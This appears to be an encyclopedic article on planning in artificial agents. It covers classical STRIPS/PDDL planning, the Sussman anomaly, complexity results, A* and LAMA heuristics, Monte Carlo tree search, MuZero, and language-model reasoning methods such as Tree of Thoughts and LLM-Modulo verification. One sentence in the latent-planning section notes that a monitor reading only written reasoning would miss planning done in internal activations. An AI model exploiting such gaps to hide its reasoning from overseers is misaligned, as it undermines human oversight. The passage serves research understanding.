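# Planning and foresight in artificial agents, and how they are tested

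## What counts as planning, and what forms does it take in artificial agents?

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out which actions will lead from the current situation to a desired one, and in what order, before committing to them. Researchers have studied it since the 1960s, first in robots and puzzle-solving programs, later in game-playing systems, and now in language models that write software or operate a computer. An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result. Not all agents plan, and it can be hard to tell which ones do, because on many tasks a system that never looks ahead can behave exactly like one that does.

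### States, actions and plans

The basic vocabulary of planning comes from STRIPS, a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. The name now usually refers to the program's input language. A *state* describes everything that matters to the task at one moment. STRIPS represents it as a list of true facts and counts any fact not on the list as false. An *action* has *preconditions*, facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and *effects*, facts it makes true or false. A *goal* is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one that satisfies the goal, and each action's preconditions must hold when the agent takes it.

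The standard notation today is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Drew McDermott and colleagues developed it in 1998, mainly so that programs could compete on the same problems in the International Planning Competition. A *planner* is a program that takes a PDDL description and looks for a plan. Here is one action, for lifting a block off another block and putting it on the table:

```
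(:action move-to-table
  :parameters (?b ?from)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (on ?b ?from))
  :effect (and (on-table ?b)
               (clear ?from)
               (not (on ?b ?from))))
```

Names that start with a question mark are variables. If `?b` is C and `?from` is A, the action is "move C from A to the table". It requires that C is on A and that nothing is on C. Afterwards, C is on the table and no longer on A, and A is clear.

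Classical planning of this kind assumes that the planner has complete information about the starting state, that each action has one certain result, and that nothing else changes the world in the meantime. These assumptions rarely all hold for agents outside the laboratory, but the definitions of goal and plan still apply well enough.

### The three-block problem

The action above belongs to the blocks world, a table with equal-sized cubes on it, where an arm may move one block at a time and only if no other block is on top of it. In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux admit that the domain has little direct practical significance, but note that no other example has appeared as often in the planning literature.

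The most famous blocks-world problem has three blocks. C is on A, B is on the table by itself, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The problem is called the Sussman anomaly after Gerald Sussman, who made it widely known in the 1970s, though Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, credit Allen Brown with proposing it.

Many planners of the early 1970s split a goal into parts and finished one part before starting another, which could force them to undo their own work. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. If the program starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and A onto B, but must then take A off again before it can put B on C. If it starts with "B on C", it needs only one move, but this leaves A at the bottom of a three-block tower, and the program must take B back off C to free A.

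The plan that works mixes the two parts:

| Move | Arrangement afterwards | Goal facts that hold |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | C on A; B alone | none |
| C to table | A, B and C each alone | none |
| B onto C | B on C; A alone | B on C |
| A onto B | A on B on C | both |

Choosing the middle move requires looking one step ahead. With all three blocks on the table, the arm can put A onto B or B onto C, and either move makes one goal fact true immediately. Moving B is better because it leaves A free for the next step, while putting A onto B would trap B.

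Solving the Sussman anomaly is still weak evidence that an agent looks ahead, because the agent may be following a recipe whose designer did the looking ahead. Bylander and others have pointed out that one recipe works for every blocks-world problem: put all the blocks on the table, then build the goal towers from the bottom up. Here it gives the same three moves. Gupta and Nau describe a rule that can take fewer moves on other problems, which moves a block to its final place whenever that place is ready. It also solves the Sussman anomaly, without comparing possible futures.

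### Planning compared with reacting, habit and having a goal

So success alone will not do as a definition. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions: an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, were defining agency and not planning, but their idea supplies a way to check. An agent, on their account, is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Put together, these give a workable test: **a system plans if the choice it makes now depends on predicted later consequences, and changes when those consequences change.**

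If the goal is changed to A on B and C on A when all three blocks are on the table, putting A onto B becomes the right move, because C can go on top afterwards. The blocks and the legal moves are the same as before, and putting A onto B still makes a goal fact true at once. The two versions differ only in what has to follow. A planner changes its move when the goal changes, but a system that takes any move that immediately makes a goal fact true may put A onto B in both versions and be right in only one.

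A thermostat only reacts, switching the heater on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues observe that if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the foresight is in the design process, much as with the recipe for blocks.

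Habit is harder to distinguish from planning, and researchers have studied it in animals for decades. An animal moderately trained to press a lever for food will press less once experimenters pair the food with illness, but after very long training it may keep pressing. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* describes the contrast in computational terms. One kind of learner simulates the results of its actions. Another stores a running estimate of how much reward each action has led to, which takes little computation to use but becomes outdated when the goal or some distant part of the situation changes.

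Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, built mazes to distinguish planning from simpler strategies. They linked a 6-by-6 grid of towers with removable walkways and lit a randomly chosen tower as the goal on each trial, so that no fixed route would work every time. From about 170,000 computer-generated layouts, they selected two in which the shortest path often begins by leading away from the goal, so simply heading towards the light is often a mistake. The mice chose the shorter path well above chance from their first day in each maze. The researchers warn that when a task has only a few configurations, an animal can learn to recognise each one and attach a habit to it, which closely resembles planning, and this warning applies equally to machines.

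Having a goal is also different from planning. The early planners struggled with the three-block problem even though they were given an explicit goal. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) make a related criticism of research on language models, which they say has often found traces of a future output and called that planning. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on does no planning, even though its future output is perfectly predictable.

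Many artificial agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, a form of training by trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a network frozen after training generally fails their definition of an agent, since it cannot adapt when the effects of its actions change. That seems too strict for planning. A fair version of the test changes something the system can observe, such as a wall in the maze or a rule in the instructions, and then checks whether the system changes its choice accordingly. To do this, the system needs a *world model*, meaning whatever it uses to predict the state that an action will produce. Bush and colleagues deliberately leave open how it makes the prediction, so it does not need a separate simulator.

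### Language models and the agents built on them

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network from input to output, called a *forward pass*, produces one token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the network again. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) starts from the puzzle of how models that write one token at a time can often produce text that is coherent over long stretches.

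Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text is called the *chain of thought*. Each new forward pass takes in everything written so far, so the model can use the chain as scratch paper. Developers train a *reasoning model*, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought.

A model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools (such as a web browser or a command line), a memory, and a loop in which to act. The scaffold carries out each action the model writes and feeds the result back in as new text.

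Researchers compare systems on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark is much less useful if its problems, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data, which is called *contamination*. The Sussman anomaly has been in textbooks for decades, so a language model that solves it may be recalling the answer, and its success is very weak evidence of planning. Researchers can reduce this risk by making new problems. For their tests of rhyming, Hanna and Ameisen had a model write 985 first lines of couplets, because other models might have memorised the endings of published ones.

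### Four forms of planning

*Explicit search*, the oldest form of planning, uses a separate procedure to generate possible futures and compare them. Classical planners work this way. So does MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which searches over a learned model of the game and picks the move with the best long-run prospects. Because the search is a distinct piece of software, anyone can inspect which futures it generated.

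In *written reasoning*, the model looks ahead in its chain of thought. On the three-block problem, it might write that A should go onto B, then write that this would trap B, and start over. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which corrected itself in this way in its text. The text is easy to read, but it may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer.

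In a *sequence of tool calls*, the agent acts, observes the result and then decides what to do next. ReAct, a method that Yao and colleagues published in 2023, alternates reasoning text with actions and observations. *MemPlan* (2026) describes such an agent in simulated text-based environments, where the model receives the goal, the current observation and the recent history, and returns a single command. An agent like this may write a plan at the start and then not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) includes a set-up in which the declared plan stays in the model's input while a step-by-step loop chooses the actions, and nothing enforces the plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that permission to keep acting does not guarantee reliability, because errors can accumulate as the loop continues.

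*Latent planning* takes place in a network's internal activations rather than in written text. Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. Hanna and Ameisen found that a 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen-3 family already represented "accountant" at that point, and that this representation made it more likely to choose "an". Models can also get the right output without planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave a small model, Gemma-2-2B, a rhyming task on which an earlier study had found Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing the rhyme in advance. Gemma rhymed too, but they found no sign that it had chosen the word before reaching the end of the line. Latent planning matters for safety because a monitor that reads only a model's written reasoning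 would miss it.

The forms mix freely in practice. A coding agent can reason in writing, call tools and represent later words internally, all within one task.

### Why planning is hard

Listing every possible state quickly becomes impractical as a planning problem grows. If a state consists of *n* facts that can each be true or false, there are up to 2ⁿ states, and every added object brings several new facts. Helmert (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the blocks world has 13 states with three blocks, 58,941,091 with ten, and about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ with eighteen.

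A problem can have many states and still be easy, as the recipe for blocks shows. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives stronger evidence that planning can be hard, by proving that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Computer scientists generally assume that these problems have no fast general solution, though Bylander noted that nobody had proved this.

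Bylander's proof has two parts. The first shows that a computer needs only modest memory to check whether some plan of at most *N* steps leads from one state to another. The algorithm tries every possible state as the midpoint and checks each half in the same way, with *N*/2 steps. A plan never needs to visit a state twice, so *N* is at most about 2ⁿ, and after roughly *n* halvings only single steps remain. The computer therefore holds about *n* states in memory at once, even if the plan has close to 2ⁿ steps. The second part shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. It turns each possible step of a memory-limited computer into a STRIPS action, so that finding a plan amounts to finding out whether the computer reaches a given result. A planner that was fast on every STRIPS problem could therefore be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

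Simplifying the actions helps surprisingly little, since the result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. If actions are limited to one precondition and one effect, the exact difficulty is still unknown. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, found a problem of this kind with only six facts whose shortest plan takes 39 actions.

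Much of the difficulty comes from actions that make facts false. For example, putting A onto B makes it false that B is clear. Bylander showed that if actions could only add facts, the shortest plan would never have more steps than there are facts, and the problem would drop to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, though it could still be hard to solve.

The difficulty of planning also depends on which plans are acceptable. *Satisficing planning* accepts any valid plan, and in the blocks world that is easy. Finding a shortest plan there is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Gupta and Nau traced this difficulty to what they call deadlocks. Suppose block A is on C and D is on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Each upper block is in the other's way, so one of them has to wait on the table. When many deadlocks overlap, the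 hard part is choosing which blocks to set aside so that the fewest moves resolve them all.

Under the usual assumptions, these worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every problem, though a method could still be fast on most of the problems people care about. Practical planners are designed for those problems, and they guide their search with a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal.

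## How do programs plan by searching through possible futures?

A program that plans by explicit search explores a tree. The root is the current state, each branch is an action, and every action leads to a new state with its own branches. No program can examine the whole tree of a hard problem, so search methods differ mainly in how they choose which state to examine next.

### Best-first search and A*

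*Best-first search* keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet examined. At each step it takes the most promising state off the list, works out where every possible action would lead, and adds the new states to the list. It stops when the state it takes off the list satisfies the goal.

In *greedy* best-first search, "most promising" means closest to the goal according to the heuristic. This often finds a plan quickly, but the plan can be much longer than necessary, because the program ignores how many actions it has already used. A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, counts those actions too. It always takes the state *n* with the lowest value of

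*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g*(*n*) is the number of actions used to reach *n* and *h*(*n*) is the heuristic's estimate of how many are still to come. So *f*(*n*) estimates the length of a whole plan that passes through *n*. If some actions cost more than others, *g* and *h* add up costs instead.

If *h* never overestimates, A* returns a shortest plan. Suppose A* were about to return a ten-action plan when an eight-action plan exists. Some state on the eight-action plan would still be on the list, with an *f* of at most eight, so A* would have taken that state first.

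A search method is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists (given enough time and memory), and *optimal* if it always returns a best plan by a chosen measure, such as number of steps. On a problem with finitely many states, A* has all three properties as long as its heuristic never overestimates. Greedy best-first search is sound and complete but not optimal. Some planners search faster at the risk of missing a plan that exists. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) explains that the planner FF starts with a fast search that never reverses a decision, which can lead it into a dead end. FF then falls back on greedy best-first search.

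### How a planner gets its heuristic

A route-finding program can use straight-line distance as its heuristic. A general planner has to derive its heuristic from a PDDL description alone, whether the problem involves blocks, lorries or satellites.

The most influential way to estimate how many actions a plan will need is to pretend that actions never make anything false. In this *relaxed* version of the blocks world, when the planner moves C from A to the table, C counts as being on both, so no action can undo the work of another. The planner solves the relaxed problem and uses the number of actions in that solution as its estimate for the real one.

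The three-block problem, where C starts on A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C, shows how well this can work. The table gives *h*, the length of the shortest relaxed plan, for all three possible first moves and for the two second moves that make a goal fact true.

| Move | *g* | *h* | Moves really still needed | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: C to table | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| First: B onto C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
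| First: C onto B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Second, after C to table: B onto C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Second, after C to table: A onto B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A* goes straight to the right plan without taking the tempting second move, A onto B. It does so even though the heuristic underestimates how many moves would still be needed after that one. In the relaxed problem, A still counts as being on B after the planner lifts it off, so the planner can put B onto C and stop. In the real problem, it would also have to put A back on B.

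The relaxed problem must be quick to solve, because the planner solves a new one for every state it evaluates. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), which describes a planner for business processes at the software company SAP, cites Bylander's results that a program can decide in polynomial time whether any relaxed plan exists, but that finding the shortest one is still NP-hard. FF therefore looks for a relaxed plan that may not be the shortest. It builds up layers of reachable facts until the goal facts appear, then works backwards and picks actions that achieve them. The resulting estimate can be too high, so A* with this heuristic might miss the shortest plan, but that hardly matters for satisficing planning. If the goal facts never appear in the layers, the real problem has no solution from that state either, and the planner can safely discard the state.

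LAMA, a planner that won its part of the International Planning Competition in 2008, combines this heuristic with one based on *landmarks*. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan. In the three-block problem, "A is clear" is a landmark, because nothing can move A while C is on top of it. LAMA favours states that have already achieved many landmarks. It keeps a separate list of states for each heuristic and takes states from each list in turn, so that one heuristic can help where the other is misleading (Richter and Westphal, 2014, *The LAMA Planner*). It also keeps extra lists for states reached by *preferred operators*, which are actions that look useful in the relaxed plan or lead towards a landmark. Whenever the search finds a state with a better estimate than any before, LAMA takes the next 1,000 states from these extra lists.

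LAMA first uses greedy best-first search to look for any plan at all. It then restarts with *weighted A\**, which minimises *g* + *w* · *h*. A large weight *w* makes the search almost greedy, and *w* = 1 gives ordinary A\*. LAMA lowers the weight step by step and keeps improving its plan until time runs out. Richter and Westphal found that making the heuristics account for action costs did not help, and that in some domains a search that ignored costs solved far more problems.

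Language models can now write heuristics too. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked a model for 25 heuristics per domain, each as a Python function, and kept the one that solved the most training problems. They ran greedy best-first search on 720 larger test problems from eight domains. The search solved 120 with no heuristic, 243 with FF's heuristic, and 373 with heuristics written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. In the blocks world, it solved 66 of 90 problems with R1's heuristic and 24 with FF's, but in a floor-painting domain it solved only 4 with R1's and 10 with FF's. A bad heuristic can waste time but cannot produce an invalid plan, because the search program still checks every action.

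### Monte Carlo tree search

Board games need a different approach. An opponent makes half of the moves, so there is no fixed sequence of actions to find, and in a game like Go it is very hard to write a formula that says who is ahead. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, estimates how good a move is by sampling many possible continuations. Each sample, called a *simulation*, has four steps:

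1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in its tree until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds a new position there.
3. Evaluation: it estimates who will win from the new position. In the original method, it plays random moves to the end of the game, which is called a *playout*.
4. Backing up: it adds the result to the average of every move on the path, counting one player's win as the other's loss, and increases each move's visit count by one.

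After hundreds or thousands of simulations, the program usually plays the move it has visited most.

The selection step has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. A standard rule, from Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári in 2006, picks the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *Q* is the move's average result so far, *n* is how many times the program has tried it, *N* is the number of visits to the position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose move A has an average of 0.6 after 10 visits, move B has 0.5 after 2, *N* is 12 and *c* is 1.4. A scores 0.6 + 1.4 × √(2.48 / 10) ≈ 1.30, and B scores 0.5 + 1.4 × √(2.48 / 2) ≈ 2.06. The program explores B, although A has the better average. If B then loses every playout, after three losses its score has fallen to about 1.23 and A's has risen to 1.33, so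 the program returns to A.

Given unlimited simulations, this search converges on the best move. A real program has to stop early, so it has no guarantee of optimality.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

Random playouts are a crude way to judge a position. In 2017 DeepMind replaced them with a neural network in AlphaGo Zero, and soon afterwards in AlphaZero, which plays chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. The network takes a position and outputs a *policy*, which gives a probability for each move, and a *value*, which estimates the result of the game. The value replaces the playout. The policy is used in selection, where each move's exploration bonus is proportional to its probability.

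This can reverse the choice in the example above. If the network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B only 0.05, the formula and constants that DeepMind later published for MuZero give scores of about 0.88 for A and 0.57 for B, so the program stays with A. The network narrows the search to moves that look sensible, but the program may neglect a good move if the network gives it a low probability.

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Training pushes the policy towards the moves that the search visited most, and the value towards the game's actual result (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). A better network improves the next search, which provides better training data. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, then a leading conventional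 program, and lost none of their 100 games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. MuZero learns a model to use in place of those rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the model's three parts. The first turns the current observation, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and any immediate reward. The third produces a policy and a value from an internal state. The search runs entirely on these internal states.

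Training only requires the numbers to lead to accurate predictions of rewards, values and good moves, so they don't have to describe the board. This was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceed it at Go, and set a new record on a set of 57 Atari video games. But the model is most reliable for the kind of play it was trained on. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested it on balancing a pole on a cart. Without the policy to guide the search, planning with the learned model did much worse than planning with the true dynamics, and extra simulations did little to close the gap.

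### How much search adds at play time

The network can also choose moves without searching, so researchers can measure how much the search helps by turning it off or changing its length. They usually give results in Elo, a rating scale on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

The largest gain from search comes in Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Its network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055. At that rating, it is slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 and would almost never win a game against the full program.

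*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller gain in chess. A language model trained on game records both evaluated positions and kept track of the board during the search.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo |
|---|---|
| none | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
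| 2,000 | 3,209 |

These gains are not directly comparable with those in Go. Strong chess players draw often, which compresses the rating scale. The chess model had also learned from evaluations that Stockfish produced by searching, so its network probably already had some of the benefit of search.

Training can replace search to some extent. In experiments with the board game Hex, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that a program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play to reach the same strength.

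Outside board games, search at play time often adds little. MuZero's Go play kept improving with searches up to 100 times longer than those used in training, but its Atari scores levelled off at around 100 simulations. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested MuZero on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots and a small version of Go, and found that most of the benefit of search came from using it to learn. On a scale where a randomly initialised policy scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100, an agent that used search throughout training but not afterwards scored 90.3, while one that never looked more than a step ahead scored 46.7.

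Search at play time helped strongly on only two of the eight tasks, the small Go board and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. On the seven tasks other than Go, raising the number of simulations to 625 gave a median score 4.7 points below normal MuZero, perhaps because small errors in the learned model add up. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated planning. If so, a high score on them is weak evidence that an agent looks ahead well.

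Ataraxos plays Stratego, a war game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. A separate network guesses the identities of the hidden pieces, and the program searches by trying out its moves against many such guesses. This search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218 but increased the time per move from about 0.004 seconds to 1.26 seconds.

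AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, uses an AlphaZero-style search to look for mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks each step. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) increased the search 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips. This raised the share of problems solved by more than 10 percentage points on two sets of competition problems. Training the system on variations of each hard problem added another 15 points but took far more computing.

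### What search needs, and why open-ended tasks often lack it

Search needs a model that predicts what each action will do. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists what a program must supply before tree search can play a game: the legal actions, the state after each action, whose turn it is, and the final rewards. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) introduced a way for a language model to write that program from a game's rulebook, and this can now be done for board games. When *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) tested the approach on Connect Four, tree search using the model's code beat the same language model choosing moves directly by 29 games to 1. But few real tasks come with a rulebook that states everything that can happen.

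The program also needs a way to score states before it reaches the end, and search can fail when those scores are unreliable. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with one that tried all moves evenly, without guidance from the policy, performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. The value estimates were unreliable for moves the agent would rarely make, so the search picked moves whose value was overestimated. Ataraxos had a similar weakness. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for departing from the network's policy, Ataraxos's rating fell to 1,733, well below that of the network without any search. For ordinary conversation, Schultz and colleagues call the design of a good value function an open question.

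Finally, the choices must be few enough to compare. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, has five possible actions at each step, so five steps give 3,125 sequences. A language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences. AlphaProof faces a similar problem because a proof step can be almost any line of text. Its search considers only a limited number of steps proposed by its network, and samples more along promising paths. This works partly because Lean shows exactly what each step does and verifies a finished proof with certainty.

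An agent that has to win back an unhappy customer by email has none of these advantages. It cannot reliably predict how the customer will respond, it has no reliable way to score a half-finished exchange, and it can word each message in countless ways. It also cannot send a message to see what happens and then take it back, as a search program does with every move it considers.

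## How do language models plan in written reasoning?

Before a language model emails an unhappy customer, it can write down several possible messages and the likely reply to each. It can plan like this about almost anything that people can describe in words, without a simulator or rulebook. However, its predictions may be wrong, and it may miss options worth considering.

### Text as working memory

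A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy or hard. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a system cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Writing out reasoning before answering gives the model more computation, since 500 tokens of reasoning mean 500 more forward passes.

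The text also works as a memory. On the three-block problem, where C starts on A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C, a model might write:

| Text | What it stores |
|---|---|
| "C to the table. Now A, B and C are each alone." | the current state |
| "Next I could put A onto B or B onto C." | candidate steps |
| "A onto B would trap B, so not that one." | a dead end |

Later forward passes can read these results instead of working them out again.

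A search program can reliably look up whether it has reached a state before and which state to return to after a dead end. A language model has to find this information in a long text where outdated states appear alongside the current one. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) describes a model that, while grouping points into clusters, kept using points it had already merged into other clusters.

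### How models learn to try, check and backtrack

The simplest arrangement is a single chain of thought. At first, researchers got models to write one by putting worked examples in the prompt. The reinforcement learning that produces today's reasoning models mostly uses problems whose answers a program can check. The basic procedure is:

1. The model writes many chains of thought for the same problem.
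2. A program checks each final answer, for example by comparing it with a known number or running tests on the model's code.
3. Training makes the tokens in successful chains more likely and those in failed chains less likely.

A model can learn to backtrack without being shown how. If chains in which it writes "wait, that uses the 8 twice" and goes back a step reach the correct answer more often, training strengthens the habit. But a reward that depends only on the answer is the same whether the chain is direct or repeats itself first. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared successful traces from OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on one maths problem, and found repetition and inconsistent logic in all three.

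Another method is to train a model on the written record of a real search, which requires choosing which search to imitate. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared search records for CountDown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Searches that kept more options open at each step found more solutions but produced longer records, and no strategy was best on both measures.

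### Tree of Thoughts

In the second arrangement, an outside program does the branching. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tested this on the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the method works like this:

1. The program asks the model for possible next steps, such as "10 − 4 = 6, leaving 6, 9 and 13".
2. It asks the model how likely each set of remaining numbers is to reach 24.
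3. It keeps the most promising steps and repeats the process from each of them. Here, 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with the tree. The improvement took a lot of computation. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the program visited about 70 nodes per puzzle and called the model four times for each node, or about 280 times in total.

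Kambhampati and colleagues criticize the comparison with search. They describe the tree as a way to generate varied prompts, which the researchers had to design separately for each kind of problem, and they found that the model's own criticisms on this puzzle were often wrong. The program discards steps that the model rates poorly, so one mistaken rating can permanently rule out the solution. Still, the rise from 4% to 74% shows that GPT-4 could often find the right steps but wasn't exploring enough possible steps. Reasoning models now do much of this branching inside a single chain, though newer software such as *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) still includes the method.

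### A model that proposes and a program that checks

The third arrangement combines the model with a formal tool. In the *LLM-Modulo* framework of Kambhampati and colleagues, the model proposes a complete plan and critics examine it. Some critics, such as VAL for problems written in PDDL, check correctness. VAL is a program that runs through a plan and tests whether each action's preconditions hold. Other critics judge style or preference, and these may themselves be language models. If a correctness critic rejects the plan, the framework returns the criticism to the model and asks for another plan. The feedback can be just "try again", a single error or a full list of errors.

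An exchange in Schepanowski and Ling (2025), *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, shows how a repair can work. Their test was the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3-by-3 grid with one empty space until the numbers are in order. A model proposed 18 moves, and a program applied them one by one. The first seven were legal and led to this board:

```
5 6 1
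2 _ 3
4 7 8
```

The eighth move was invalid because it slid tile 1, which was not next to the space. The program gave the model the board at that point, the invalid move and the length of the shortest solution from there, which was 12 moves. The model answered with 12 moves that solved the puzzle. The first slid tile 6 down, and the other eleven were exactly the rest of its original plan, which had left out only that one move.

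With this kind of feedback and up to three more attempts, GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of 50 puzzles, up from 30%. The explanations may not account for all of that improvement. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved, but neither ever did better with an explanation than when the program returned only the last valid board.

Because the verifier VAL checks every plan, the LLM-Modulo framework is sound, provided that the formal description is right. It is not complete, because it can find only plans that the model proposes. Kambhampati and colleagues report that success in the blocks world rose to 82% within 15 rounds of feedback. In a version with misleading names for the actions and objects, success reached only about 10%, because the model rarely suggested a plausible plan for the verifier to correct.

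### Translating the problem or writing the heuristic

The model can also leave the planning to a separate planner. A user describes a delivery problem in ordinary English, the model translates it into PDDL, and the planner searches for a plan. The planner's guarantees apply only to the problem as written in PDDL. If the PDDL omits the fact that a lorry needs fuel, the planner may return a plan that is valid under that description but in which the lorry would run out of fuel.

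Kambhampati and colleagues want experts to check such a description once for each domain, after which verifiers and planners can reuse it. They also think using a model only for translation wastes much of what it knows. This restricts users to problems PDDL can express and a planner can solve in reasonable time, while a model can suggest plans for problems well outside those limits.

If the model writes only the heuristic, its mistakes can at worst slow the search down. The blocks world heuristic that DeepSeek R1 wrote, which Corrêa and colleagues used in the tests described earlier, adds 1 for each misplaced block, plus 2 for every block on top of that block. If all three blocks in the three-block problem are on the table, putting B onto C leaves only A misplaced, for a score of 1. Putting A onto B leaves B misplaced with a block on top of it, for a score of at least 3. The search favors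 the lower score, so it correctly puts B onto C.

The same function works for problems of any size. Corrêa and colleagues chose among R1's heuristics using blocks-world problems with at most 29 blocks, then tested the chosen one on problems with up to 488. Model use for all their experiments cost about $7. This approach needs a formal description of the domain, so it can't be used in the unhappy customer example.

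### Should a model certify its own plans?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model should propose plans but never certify that they are correct. If a model produces its criticism by recalling text that looks similar, they argue, the criticism is as much a guess as the plan was. Many people expect self-checking to work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but this is true of a program that actually carries out the check.

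They support this with experiments on graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise and revise its own answers gave worse results than accepting its first answer, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

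A person who keeps prompting a language model until its plan looks right may be supplying the answer without noticing. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) therefore recommends that an external verifier both give the feedback and certify the final plan.

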